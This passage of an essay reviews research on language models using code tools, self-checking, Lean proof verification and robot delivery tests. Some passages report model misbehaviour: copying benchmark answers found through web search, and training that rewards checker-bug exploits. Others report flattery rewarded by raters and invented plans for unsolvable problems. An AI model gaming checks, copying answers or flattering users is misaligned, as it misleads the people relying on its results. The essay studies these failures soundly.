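| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the 512 hard problems, eight attempts with Python solved slightly more (68.7%) than 256 attempts in text. Over 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems (about 79) were solved only with Python and 1.8% (about 9) only in text. Chance may explain some of those 9, but they are consistent with the gap in the proof.

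The comparison has a serious weakness because only the model with Python had gone through the reward training. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model with rewards, but they left it out of this comparison. They cite earlier findings that such training improves a text model's first attempt but can leave it solving fewer problems over many attempts. If that holds here, the untrained text-only model is harder to beat than the trained one at 256 attempts, but probably easier to beat at one attempt. The rise from 35.9% to 51.3% at one attempt therefore mixes the effects of Python and training. Lin and Xu could have separated these effects by running the same test on the trained text-only model and on the untrained model with Python.

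Lin and Xu also tested whether Python helped only as a calculator. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1 (computation can't solve it) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). Python helped most with the problems rated highest. But even on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python was about 9 percentage points ahead of the model without it after 256 attempts.

That gain is hard to interpret because Gemini based its ratings partly on a solution idea supplied with each problem. The problems ask for a final answer rather than a proof, so a problem with an abstract official solution may still be solvable by trying many cases.

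Lin and Xu's examples show both good and doubtful uses of the tool. In one, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. It reasoned its way to an equation with no neat solution, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and returned 940. It was sensible to leave the calculation to a program, since doing it in words would have been impractical.

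In another example, the model guessed that the answer was √3 and used Python to try other cases. It then wrote "This doesn't seem to help" and turned to algebra, although Lin and Xu describe the trials as confirming the guess. The algebra relied on a certain number being positive, but that number was −1/2 in the case that had suggested √3. The model still answered √3, so grading only final answers can't detect the faulty reasoning.

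Using the tool more didn't necessarily help either. Lin and Xu developed a training method that encourages the model to run code earlier. On AIME 2025, the average first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy did not detectably change.

### Tools that only call the same model

Some of the benefit of tools may come from organising the model's reasoning rather than from anything outside the model. In 2025, researchers gave language models "cognitive tools", each of which was a separate call to the same model with its own instructions. The calls analysed the question, recalled similar problems with their solutions, checked an answer, or looked for the step where the reasoning went wrong. With these tools, GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2024 rose from 32% to 53%. A table in the same paper gives lower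 figures, 26.7% and 43.3%, but the gain is still large.

Lin and Xu's proof gives no reason to expect this, since each call returns text that the model could have written without the call. The improvement must have come from how the calls arranged the work. In a test on other mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.8% on its own, 66.0% with a single prompt listing reasoning steps to follow, and 80.0% with the separate calls. The smallest Qwen model tested gained only about 2 points on AIME 2024, so a model may need to be fairly capable to benefit.

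However, the system also had a code tool, which it used whenever the model tried to write a program. In the paper's worked example, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the greatest common divisor of 3,339, 2,961 and 1,491. On its own, it made an arithmetic error and answered 3. With the tools, it correctly answered 21, but that answer came from the output of a Python program. Some of the reported gains may therefore be due to exact computation.

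If organisation explains even part of the gain, a higher score with tools doesn't prove that the model lacked information or computing power. It may have had both and used them badly. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that vision training helped models use category knowledge they already had.

### Current scores with and without tools

Developers of leading models often report scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in many fields, some with images. For a few 2026 models, scores both with and without tools are public. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* gives Anthropic's figures for that model, and *Humanity’s Last Exam* summarises the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reproduces the figures DeepSeek published for its V4-Pro model.

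| | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |

All three models did better with tools, but each got most of its score without them. DeepSeek's model gained about twice as much as the others and overtook Opus 4.8, which may be because a weaker model has more to look up. The gains aren't strictly comparable, though, because DeepSeek doesn't specify which tools it used.

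The comparison is often incomplete for newer models. OpenAI lists scores with tools for GPT-6 Astra (57.2%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (65.0%), but no scores without tools.

Claude Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code. Software condensed its working text every 50,000 tokens, which let it continue for up to 3 million tokens. Its extra 7.9 points with tools could therefore come from information, computation, memory, working for longer, or some combination of these.

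Web access also creates the risk that a model finds the exam's answers instead of working them out. In the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Another Claude model then checked the transcripts for signs of copied answers, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more cases after improving its detection method, which lowered the score with tools only from 53.1% to 53.0%. This small change is reassuring only about copying that a detector can find.

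A more careful way to measure what tools add is to train a comparable model without them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) does this for agents that use tools on images, for example to enlarge part of a picture. It compares each agent with a version that has no access to tools, and with a model trained on data from the same source to reason in words alone. The words-only model did as well as the agents or better on several tests of reading text in images, understanding charts and solving mathematics problems.

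The different systems also solved many of the same problems. Many of the agents' tool calls failed or only confirmed something the agent already had. One agent, DeepEyesV2, wrote an average of 445 tokens per problem, compared with 275 for the model that reasoned in words.

This needn't contradict Lin and Xu. Their argument predicts a gain when a tool's result is hard to guess or would take too long to write out. Enlarging a picture that the model can already read meets neither condition. In the savings example, looking up the bank balance should help far more than using a calculator to confirm that twelve times 2,000 is 24,000.

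### When tools mislead

When a tool call fails, the error message stays in the text the model reads. In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) counted these failures when Qwen3-8B attempted the AIME 2024 problems with Python. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer averaged 14.6 failed calls, compared with 2.0 for correct attempts. The medians were much closer, at 4 and 1, so some attempts with very many failures must have raised the average for wrong answers.

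These counts have the same weakness as the totals in the office archive. A hard problem could cause both the failed calls and the wrong answer, in which case the failures themselves would do no harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore intervened, using software that edits the model's working text as it goes:

1. When the model corrects a failed call, the software deletes the failed attempts and keeps the successful one.
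2. If the model is still stuck after two more turns, the software deletes the whole episode and lets the model start again from the point before it.
3. After two such restarts in a row, it tells the model to stop using the tool for now and reason by hand.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2. A larger Qwen model also improved, from 71.7% to 76.0%. The experiment makes it much more likely that failed calls do harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the error messages, because the model also got fresh starts. In one transcript that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model stopped checking its work as errors accumulated and reached a wrong conclusion too quickly.

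Sometimes a model reasons soundly but uses the tool in the wrong way. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dividing 1000! by 800! × 2!, where 1000! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. When the model's Python program calculated the factorials and then divided, it failed because the result was too large for the type of number it used. Cancelling the common factors first solved the problem. On another question, about finding a prime number among the digits of π, writing one complete program worked better than going step by step.

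Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on both approaches, then on a stronger model's choices between them. The second stage raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the small model solved with code from 6.6% to 26.7%. The paper's introduction reports that accuracy rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, but its results table lists those figures as the share of answers that contained code, whether or not they were correct. The table omits correct answers without code, so it doesn't show how many more problems the model solved overall.

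An error message shows the model that something went wrong, but the model gets no such warning from an out-of-date web page or a calculation based on the wrong figures. If it looks up a joint account and treats the whole balance as one person's savings, the spreadsheet will return an exact number of months, and advice based on that number could be badly wrong. A sensible friend might notice that the balance seemed high for someone who had just been complaining about the rent. A model could learn from text to be suspicious in the same way, but mathematics problems don't test whether it has.

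## Studies of self-checking and external verification

Before a model advises someone to live on savings for a year, it could reread its draft, or a program could redo the sums. Rereading covers the whole answer, including whether the plan is reckless, but it relies on the same judgement that produced the answer. A program checks the sums independently of that judgement but can't check the rest of the advice. As with research on tools, most studies of these checks use questions with clear right answers.

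### Asking a model to look again

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction, in which a language model tries to correct its own answers without outside feedback. The models struggled to improve their answers to reasoning questions and sometimes made them worse.

Some arithmetic helps explain how a second look can do harm. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the model fixes on review, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Its accuracy after the review is

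$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)f$$

so reviewing helps only if $(1-p)f$ is larger than $ps$. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. It then fixes 5 of its 20 wrong answers and spoils 8 of its 80 right ones, which leaves it with 77. This model was two and a half times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it had four times as many right answers to spoil. A model that starts at 95% would have to be more than 19 times as likely to fix as to spoil.

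If an outside checker flags only wrong answers, the model keeps its right answers, so $s$ is zero and accuracy can't fall.

The request to review may also mislead the model. People mostly ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, and a model could easily learn this from text. Some of the harm from self-review may therefore come from the model treating the question as a sign that its answer is wrong, rather than from an inability to find errors.

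*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued the opposite of Huang and colleagues. Both papers appeared before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

### Models that propose and programs that check

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group thinks that models should guess solutions and other programs should check them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes such a system, in which at least one checker must be sound, meaning it never passes a plan that doesn't work.

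Suppose block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to have B on top of A, moving one block at a time. The system works like this:

1. The model writes a plan, which begins by picking up B.
2. The checker simulates the plan move by move and stops at the first move, because A is in the way.
3. The software adds this objection to the text the model reads and asks for another plan.
4. The model now moves A to the table and puts B on it. The checker passes the plan.

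The model can also translate plans into a form the checker can read and help people fill in missing details of what they want. People still have to provide or approve the rules and the goal.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati praises models' ability to generate ideas but doesn't think that a model's success with an external checker shows that the model can reason. This understates the model's contribution. With four options for each of 20 moves, there are about a trillion possible plans. A random guesser with a sound checker would be useless, so a model that finds a working plan within a few tries must be doing much of the planning.

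*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1, which planned better than earlier models but was still unreliable on harder problems. It often failed to notice that a problem had no solution, and in most of those cases it wrote an incoherent plan. The researchers added outside checkers on their five hardest sets of problems, which included block puzzles needing at least 20 moves and trips through ten cities. Their results suggest that reasoning models make better guesses and better use of the checker's feedback. In some domains, though, a smaller and cheaper model with a checker did as well or better.

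Showing that no plan exists is much harder than checking a plan. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and anyone with the data could add up its length. Researchers needed another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer to prove that no route was shorter. So it is unsurprising that o1 found unsolvable problems difficult. But it could have written "I couldn't find a plan" without proving anything, and that would have been much more sensible than inventing one.

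### Training a model to check itself

Models can learn to check their work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to produce solutions with models trained to judge whether their own solutions are right. Training to judge made even small models much better at judging their own solutions and better at judging other models' solutions. These models also caught and corrected more errors partway through their reasoning. Training only to produce solutions improved checking very little, and sometimes made it worse.

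This suggests that models from 2023 may have been poor at self-correction partly because nobody had trained them for it. It also means that a model's ability to answer questions is weak evidence that it can check answers, at least for small models.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad provided more impressive evidence. Contestants, who are school students, have to write full proofs, so guessing the right number earns very little. A version of Google DeepMind's Deep Think reached gold-medal level while reasoning entirely in ordinary language. OpenAI also reported that an experimental model reached gold-medal level without tools. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) cites Google's result as proof that language models can verify complex proofs.

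The olympiad results are good evidence that a model can do difficult reasoning without an outside checker while it works. Strictly, a correct proof shows only that the model could write one, but it would be hard to write long proofs without noticing mistakes. A model that made an error in 5% of its steps and never caught any would get through a 50-step proof without an error only about 8% of the time.

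Studies in which a model checks its own answers without an external checker don't show that it could have learned to do so without one. A program may have marked many of the model's answers during training, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the model may have learned from those marks which kinds of reasoning tend to fail. The program would then have contributed to the model's ability to check itself, even if the model no longer needs it.

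*LeanPRM* (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained models on the labels. The trained models checked new proofs without using Lean. On four of five benchmarks, they did better than models trained the same way on PRM800K, a collection of steps that people had labelled. However, the two collections contain different proofs, so the advantage may come from the proofs and not from Lean's labels.

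Rewarding correct final answers can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach them. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes PROOF-R1, a training method that also checks the reasoning steps. Suppose a model is told that everyone who drove the van has a licence and that Sam drove the van, and it concludes that Sam has a licence. A program adds the opposite, "Sam has no licence", to the premises and tests whether all three statements could be true together. They can't, so the conclusion follows and the model may use it in later steps. The method improved the accuracy of four models on three sets of logic problems.

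It is hard to tell how much of a model's judgement comes from text and how much from program feedback. According to a theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues, reward training only changes the odds of responses a model could already give. A model may have learned from mathematicians' writing what a good objection to a proof looks like, and learned from rewards when to trust one. Researchers could measure each contribution by training two models that differ only in whether they receive feedback from programs, then comparing how well they find their own mistakes. Neither olympiad result included such a comparison.

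### How a proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard says in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022) that Lean "picks up on anything you say that isn't precise". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how it does this with two programs, an elaborator and a kernel:

1. A person or a model writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, using shortcuts where possible.
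2. The elaborator, which is large and complicated, translates them into a minimal logical language and fills in what the shortcuts left out. If it can't, Lean returns an error.
3. The kernel, which is small, checks the translated proof one step at a time. It accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules.

Take the statement that $0 + n = n$ for every natural number $n$ (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's definition of addition has two rules:

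$$n + 0 = n, \qquad n + (k+1) = (n+k) + 1$$

A model might try to prove the statement by applying the definition. This would work for $n + 0 = n$, which is the first rule. But for $0 + n$, Lean can't apply either rule, because $n$ could be zero or something larger. It rejects the proof with a message that the two sides are not equal by definition.

The message suggests treating the two cases separately. If $n$ is 0, the first rule gives $0 + 0 = 0$. For the other case, the model assumes that $0 + k = k$ and has to show that $0 + (k+1) = k+1$. The second rule turns the left side into $(0+k)+1$, and the assumption turns that into $k+1$. Lean accepts this proof.

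Lean's error message is useful because it shows where the proof failed, but it doesn't contain the idea of splitting the problem into cases. The model has to supply that idea, which it could have learned from any textbook on proof by induction.

Whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds or how confident the model is. A kernel can contain bugs, but programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how this matters for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in full.

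### The permanent and the determinant

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. For a matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger matrices, each product takes one number from each row and column, and the determinant subtracts some of the products while the permanent adds them all. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13-by-13 matrix already has more than six billion such products.

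Shortcuts make the determinant easy to calculate. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), explains that Anthropic's paper proves that for an $n$-by-$n$ matrix the number of operations must be at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant multiple of this, once $n$ is large". To see why this exceeds every polynomial, compare it with $n^5$, which equals $2^{5 \log n}$ if the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent in the new bound is a multiple of $(\log n)^{1/3} \times \log n$. As $n$ grows, $(\log n)^{1/3}$ eventually passes 5 or any other fixed number, even after multiplying by a small constant.

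OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two arguments look similar and that both end with diagonalization, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Both proofs have Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond what a journal would normally require.

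Nobody can see or touch a permanent, so these proofs are strong evidence that original mathematical reasoning doesn't need a body. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise a good proof unaided, because a finished proof doesn't show how many bad ideas came before it, or whether the model or Lean rejected them.

### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The result is 43.1 million lines long, and Lean's kernel checked every step.

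People had already found this proof difficult to check. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that mathematicians announced its completion in 1983, but one part had a gap that took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages to fill.

Axiom's agents found many more errors. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But in 34 places the published argument needed a more serious change. The most important concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. A 1986 proof of this theorem relied on a claim that is false for a certain group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and proved a new theorem to get round the problem.

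Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself turned out to be true. Mathematicians had believed it for 40 years on the strength of a faulty proof. This may have been luck, but experts also judge whether a result is plausible by how well it fits with everything else they know. Such judgement can be right even when a proof is wrong, and people can use it to decide which broken proofs are worth repairing. It can't replace checking every step, because it didn't reveal that this proof was broken.

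### Proving the wrong thing

Xataka lists four questions that Buzzard asks about any proof verified in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Programs can help a great deal with the last three, but the first depends on what someone meant the statement to say.

A mistake in the statement of a theorem can make its proof worthless. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so $3 - 5 = 0$. Suppose someone records their savings and spending as natural numbers and asks a model to prove that what remains will never be less than zero. Lean accepts a one-line proof however much the person plans to spend, so the theorem doesn't show that their savings will cover their spending.

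A reader can catch a wrong definition in a formal proof by noticing that the result seems too good, or by trying an example. For famous problems, it helps to use a definition that someone else wrote and many people have examined. Lean's shared library, for example, has a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

Even experts can disagree about whether a formal statement captures the original question, and running Lean again cannot settle the disagreement. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed Lean and checkers built by members of the Lean community, but that mathematicians still debated whether it answered the original problem.

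The checker itself is occasionally wrong. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you will eventually reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted proof in Lean that some number never reaches 1. ITHome's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that Kumar then found the same method could make Lean accept a plainly false statement, because the kernel skipped one of its checks. The Lean team released a fix on 28 July, the day it received the bug report.

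The bug was easy to fix, but any training or long search that rewards whatever a checker accepts will reward answers that exploit gaps in the checker as well as good ones. The checker only applies its rules, so it may take a person to notice that a disproof of a famous conjecture seems suspiciously easy.

### Deciding what is worth doing

A proof assistant also doesn't rank problems by importance or decide which to attempt next. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes 1,000 Claude agents making such decisions while formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic chose the theorem and gave the agents 60 statements to prove. A result counted only after the proof assistant Lean accepted it, but one of the agents decided how to divide the work.

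After about 27 minutes, the agents had proved three statements. The lead agent set aside 47 others that its helpers considered too hard for the time available and assigned almost all the agents to the remaining 10. They proved all 10 in about 70 minutes. The decision was sensible, and Lean did not evaluate it, though its record of finished proofs probably helped the lead agent make it.

Another assessment turned out to be too pessimistic. One agent had put the chance of finishing the hardest part at less than 1%. The lead agent later assigned that part to about 750 helpers, who split it into 2,418 smaller tasks and finished it. One bad estimate isn't much evidence about the agents' judgement in general, but it would have mattered if the team had given up because of it.

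Lean also doesn't measure how clearly a proof is written. In October, Aaronson (2026) discussed OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "horribly written", with citations that were often irrelevant. Language models do seem able to explain things clearly, however. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version and got one.

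People can supply some of this judgement as advice. When Axiom's agents formalised the Stacks Project, a huge reference work on algebraic geometry, one of the company's Lean experts first taught them a sense of taste. Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, told Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents later picked up taste on their own. If she is right, this gives some support to the view that models can learn judgement from what people say, though a company's description of its own product is weak evidence.

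### Questions without a checker

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind that proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Most social and moral questions can't be definitely tested. No program can confirm that a year without a salary is too great a risk for someone with two children. People disagree about such questions, and learning the outcome may not settle them, because the decision to go without a salary may still have been reasonable even if the person runs out of money in month ten.

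Kambhampati warns that it is easier to mistake a model for a good critic on questions like these, because nobody can write a sound checker that would expose its errors. This is a good reason to be cautious about a model's review of its own advice. But human critics lack a sound checker too, and people don't usually conclude that nobody can judge whether a joke is tactless. A model can learn from thoughtful people's writing and ratings what they would say, though neither is a sound checker. Raters can prefer a flattering answer to a good one, and training will then reward flattery.

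Programs can still check parts of such questions. *LeanPRM* suggests using exact checks on the parts of open-ended tasks that allow them, for instance by running tests on code. In the savings question, a program can check how many months the money will last. An exact figure for the months could make the whole recommendation look as well supported as the figure.

A program can also check for contradictions without being given the right answer. Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes gave opposite advice when they reversed the wording of a moral question. A program could ask both versions, compare the answers and flag a conflict. But the comparison wouldn't show which answer to change, and a model that gave the same bad advice both times would pass.

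## Tests on robots and physical tasks

Robots should be a good test of whether sensible behaviour requires a body, because the outcome of a physical task can be checked, whereas no program can check whether a joke suits a funeral. But a robot can fail to move a sofa through a doorway for different reasons. It might plan badly and push the sofa straight at a doorway that is too narrow. Or it might plan to tilt the sofa, then misjudge where the door frame is or drop the sofa halfway through. Only the bad plan is evidence about whether language teaches judgement, because the other failures come from perception and motor control.

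### Minds before language

Mice move around, handle objects and get what they want without any language, and with brains about a thousand times smaller than a person's. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, builds an argument on facts like this:

1. Animals and infants predict what objects will do, and understand what others are trying to do, before or without language.
2. They manage this in new situations after little experience, so their brains must be built to model the world from the start.
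3. Language greatly extends these models, because people can use it to share and recombine them, but it doesn't create them.
4. A system that learns only patterns in text therefore lacks the foundation, and will do badly in situations unlike those in its text.

The last step is the doubtful one, since a network needn't learn things in the order a child does. Lupyan et al. think a network can recover a model of the world from what people wrote. Understanding other people also seems to depend on language more than handling objects does, since deaf adults without a sign language had trouble reasoning about other people's false beliefs.

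Tenenbaum's best evidence comes from tests with stacked blocks. In a January 2025 study, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed pictures of the stacks to models trained on images and text. The models could name the blocks' colours, but their judgements of whether a stack would fall did not match people's. An older program, which rebuilds the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments, predicts people's answers well. Tenenbaum wrote in early 2026 that no AI system had yet matched the program's accuracy.

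Tenenbaum and colleagues then replaced the pictures with descriptions, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", and asked people whether bumping the table would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. A language model translated each description into a simulation program. Running the programs predicted people's answers almost as well as the earlier experiment with pictures had.

Tenenbaum concludes that language should be combined with models of the world rather than replace them. But when a language model writes a program that other software runs, it is doing something very like a tool call. The experiment therefore also supports the view that language and tools are enough, except that cognitive scientists wrote part of the simulation code. Since nobody programs a child's mind, Tenenbaum calls the need for this hand-written code an open problem.

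A later prototype was tested on a task closer to everyday judgement. It estimated players' strength from the results of team contests such as tug-of-war, and had to account for new facts invented by participants, such as someone having just had an energy drink. Its estimates were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words. Both methods relied on language to suggest what an energy drink might do, so the prototype's advantage came from calculating the consequences consistently.

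### Learning from video, a body or experience

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found the company AMI, thinks text contains too little information. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much by sight alone. If the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, that works out to roughly 1.7 megabytes a second.

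This comparison counts bytes rather than useful information, and as Rothschild argued, text leaves out most of the detail that people don't need. Children born blind receive none of this visual data, yet as adults they reason about other people's minds as well as sighted people do. This makes it unlikely that judgement depends on the quantity of visual data, though it doesn't show that text is enough.

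LeCun agrees that most visual detail is useless. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss systems that learn to ignore it. The aim is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. When a bottle falls, nobody can predict every droplet, so training a network to predict every pixel works badly. LeCun's alternative is to train an encoder $E$, which turns an observation into a more abstract description, together with a predictor $P$, which works only with those descriptions. In simplified form, training reduces

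$$\lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is what the system observes at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. An encoder that gave every scene the same description would reduce this error to zero without learning anything, so the training also has to prevent that.

A system with a good world model can try out actions internally and choose a sequence that reaches its goal. LeCun holds that a pure language model can't do this, and so will fail in physical situations its developers didn't train it for. According to The Next Web, his evidence that something is missing is that there are no domestic robots and no machine can do what a house cat can. Tenenbaum also wants world models but doubts they would emerge just from predicting images.

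Unlike LeCun and Tenenbaum, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that the learner needs a body, although they would accept a virtual one. They argue that even an abstract plan, such as a route through a building, depends on headroom and on how much weight the floor can bear. They also argue that descriptions leave too much out. For example, whether someone can eat a banana depends on who owns it, whether the person is allergic, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is wax. They say that even an explanation of ripeness ultimately rests on people having eaten bananas. If they are right, a system trained on text should miss constraints that people take for granted.

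The banana example partly undermines Tan and Jaiswal's argument, because they have just put most of those constraints into words. Somebody had to eat bananas to find out which ones are ripe, but a person who is allergic to bananas can learn this from other people, so it doesn't follow that every learner has to eat them. Tan and Jaiswal also argue that only long success in the real world would convince most researchers that a machine has general intelligence. That may be right, but what would persuade researchers is a separate question from what intelligence needs.

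In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) put the most emphasis on learning from consequences. An expert who approves a cake recipe judges it in advance, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good. Systems trained on advance judgements can't discover strategies that raters undervalue, and they inherit the raters' mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms. Their main example of learning from consequences is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

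If this argument is right, a text-trained system will fail to go beyond what people already know. That limit matters less for human-like judgement, because the target is roughly what people already find reasonable. It matters more when people are confidently wrong about what will happen. The experience doesn't have to be physical, since AlphaProof got all of its feedback from software.

### Passing the butter

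In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models directed a small wheeled robot around a home or office to deliver butter. The robot had a camera and a map but no arms. The models chose simple actions, such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message. The researchers picked a simple robot so that the test would measure planning and good sense more than dexterity.

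Six models tried each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control through a web page, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the building.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
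| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall average of the models, at 40%, compared with 95% for people. The people saw the building only through the robot's camera and map, so these must have provided enough information to do the tasks. People may have learned to use such information by having a body, but having one during the test does not explain their higher score.

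The waiting task shows the clearest failure of judgement. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later. The task required no dexterity, and the idea that a waiter shouldn't leave with the plate almost certainly appears in text. Claude Opus 4.1 got it right once, telling the recipient that it would leave only after they had confirmed. The models had probably learned what to do but didn't apply it, much as models rated the emotional side of words well when asked but seldom mentioned it unprompted.

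Bad planning also caused the route-planning failures. Models repeatedly picked points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Opus 4.1's 60% result to luck, because failed attempts had made the robot drift round the corner.

Other failures had little to do with judgement. Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but when it turned the robot to get a better view, it turned too far several times and got lost. The benchmark counted this as a failure to infer where the butter was. The task of noticing an absent person tests both perception and judgement, since a model could fail by not recognising an empty spot in a photo or by not asking.

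One of the six models, Gemini ER 1.5, had extra training in reasoning about physical settings but scored only 27%. This counts against the idea that such training readily supplies practical sense. However, the speed of Gemini ER 1.5 suggests that Google may have built it on a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

The models tried to drive the robot down stairs until they were told it had wheels. They then began to avoid stairs, so one sentence taught them what they could otherwise have learned from a fall. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such limit for a more complicated robot. Telling the models about the wheels didn't always prevent falls either, because a model sometimes steered the robot closer to photograph the stairs and accidentally drove it over the edge.

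These were the leading models of October 2025, so their scores shouldn't be taken as a limit on what current models can do. Tests with a robot dog show how quickly such results can go out of date.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in August 2025 in which eight Anthropic employees with little experience of robots spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Four worked with help from Claude and four without it. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

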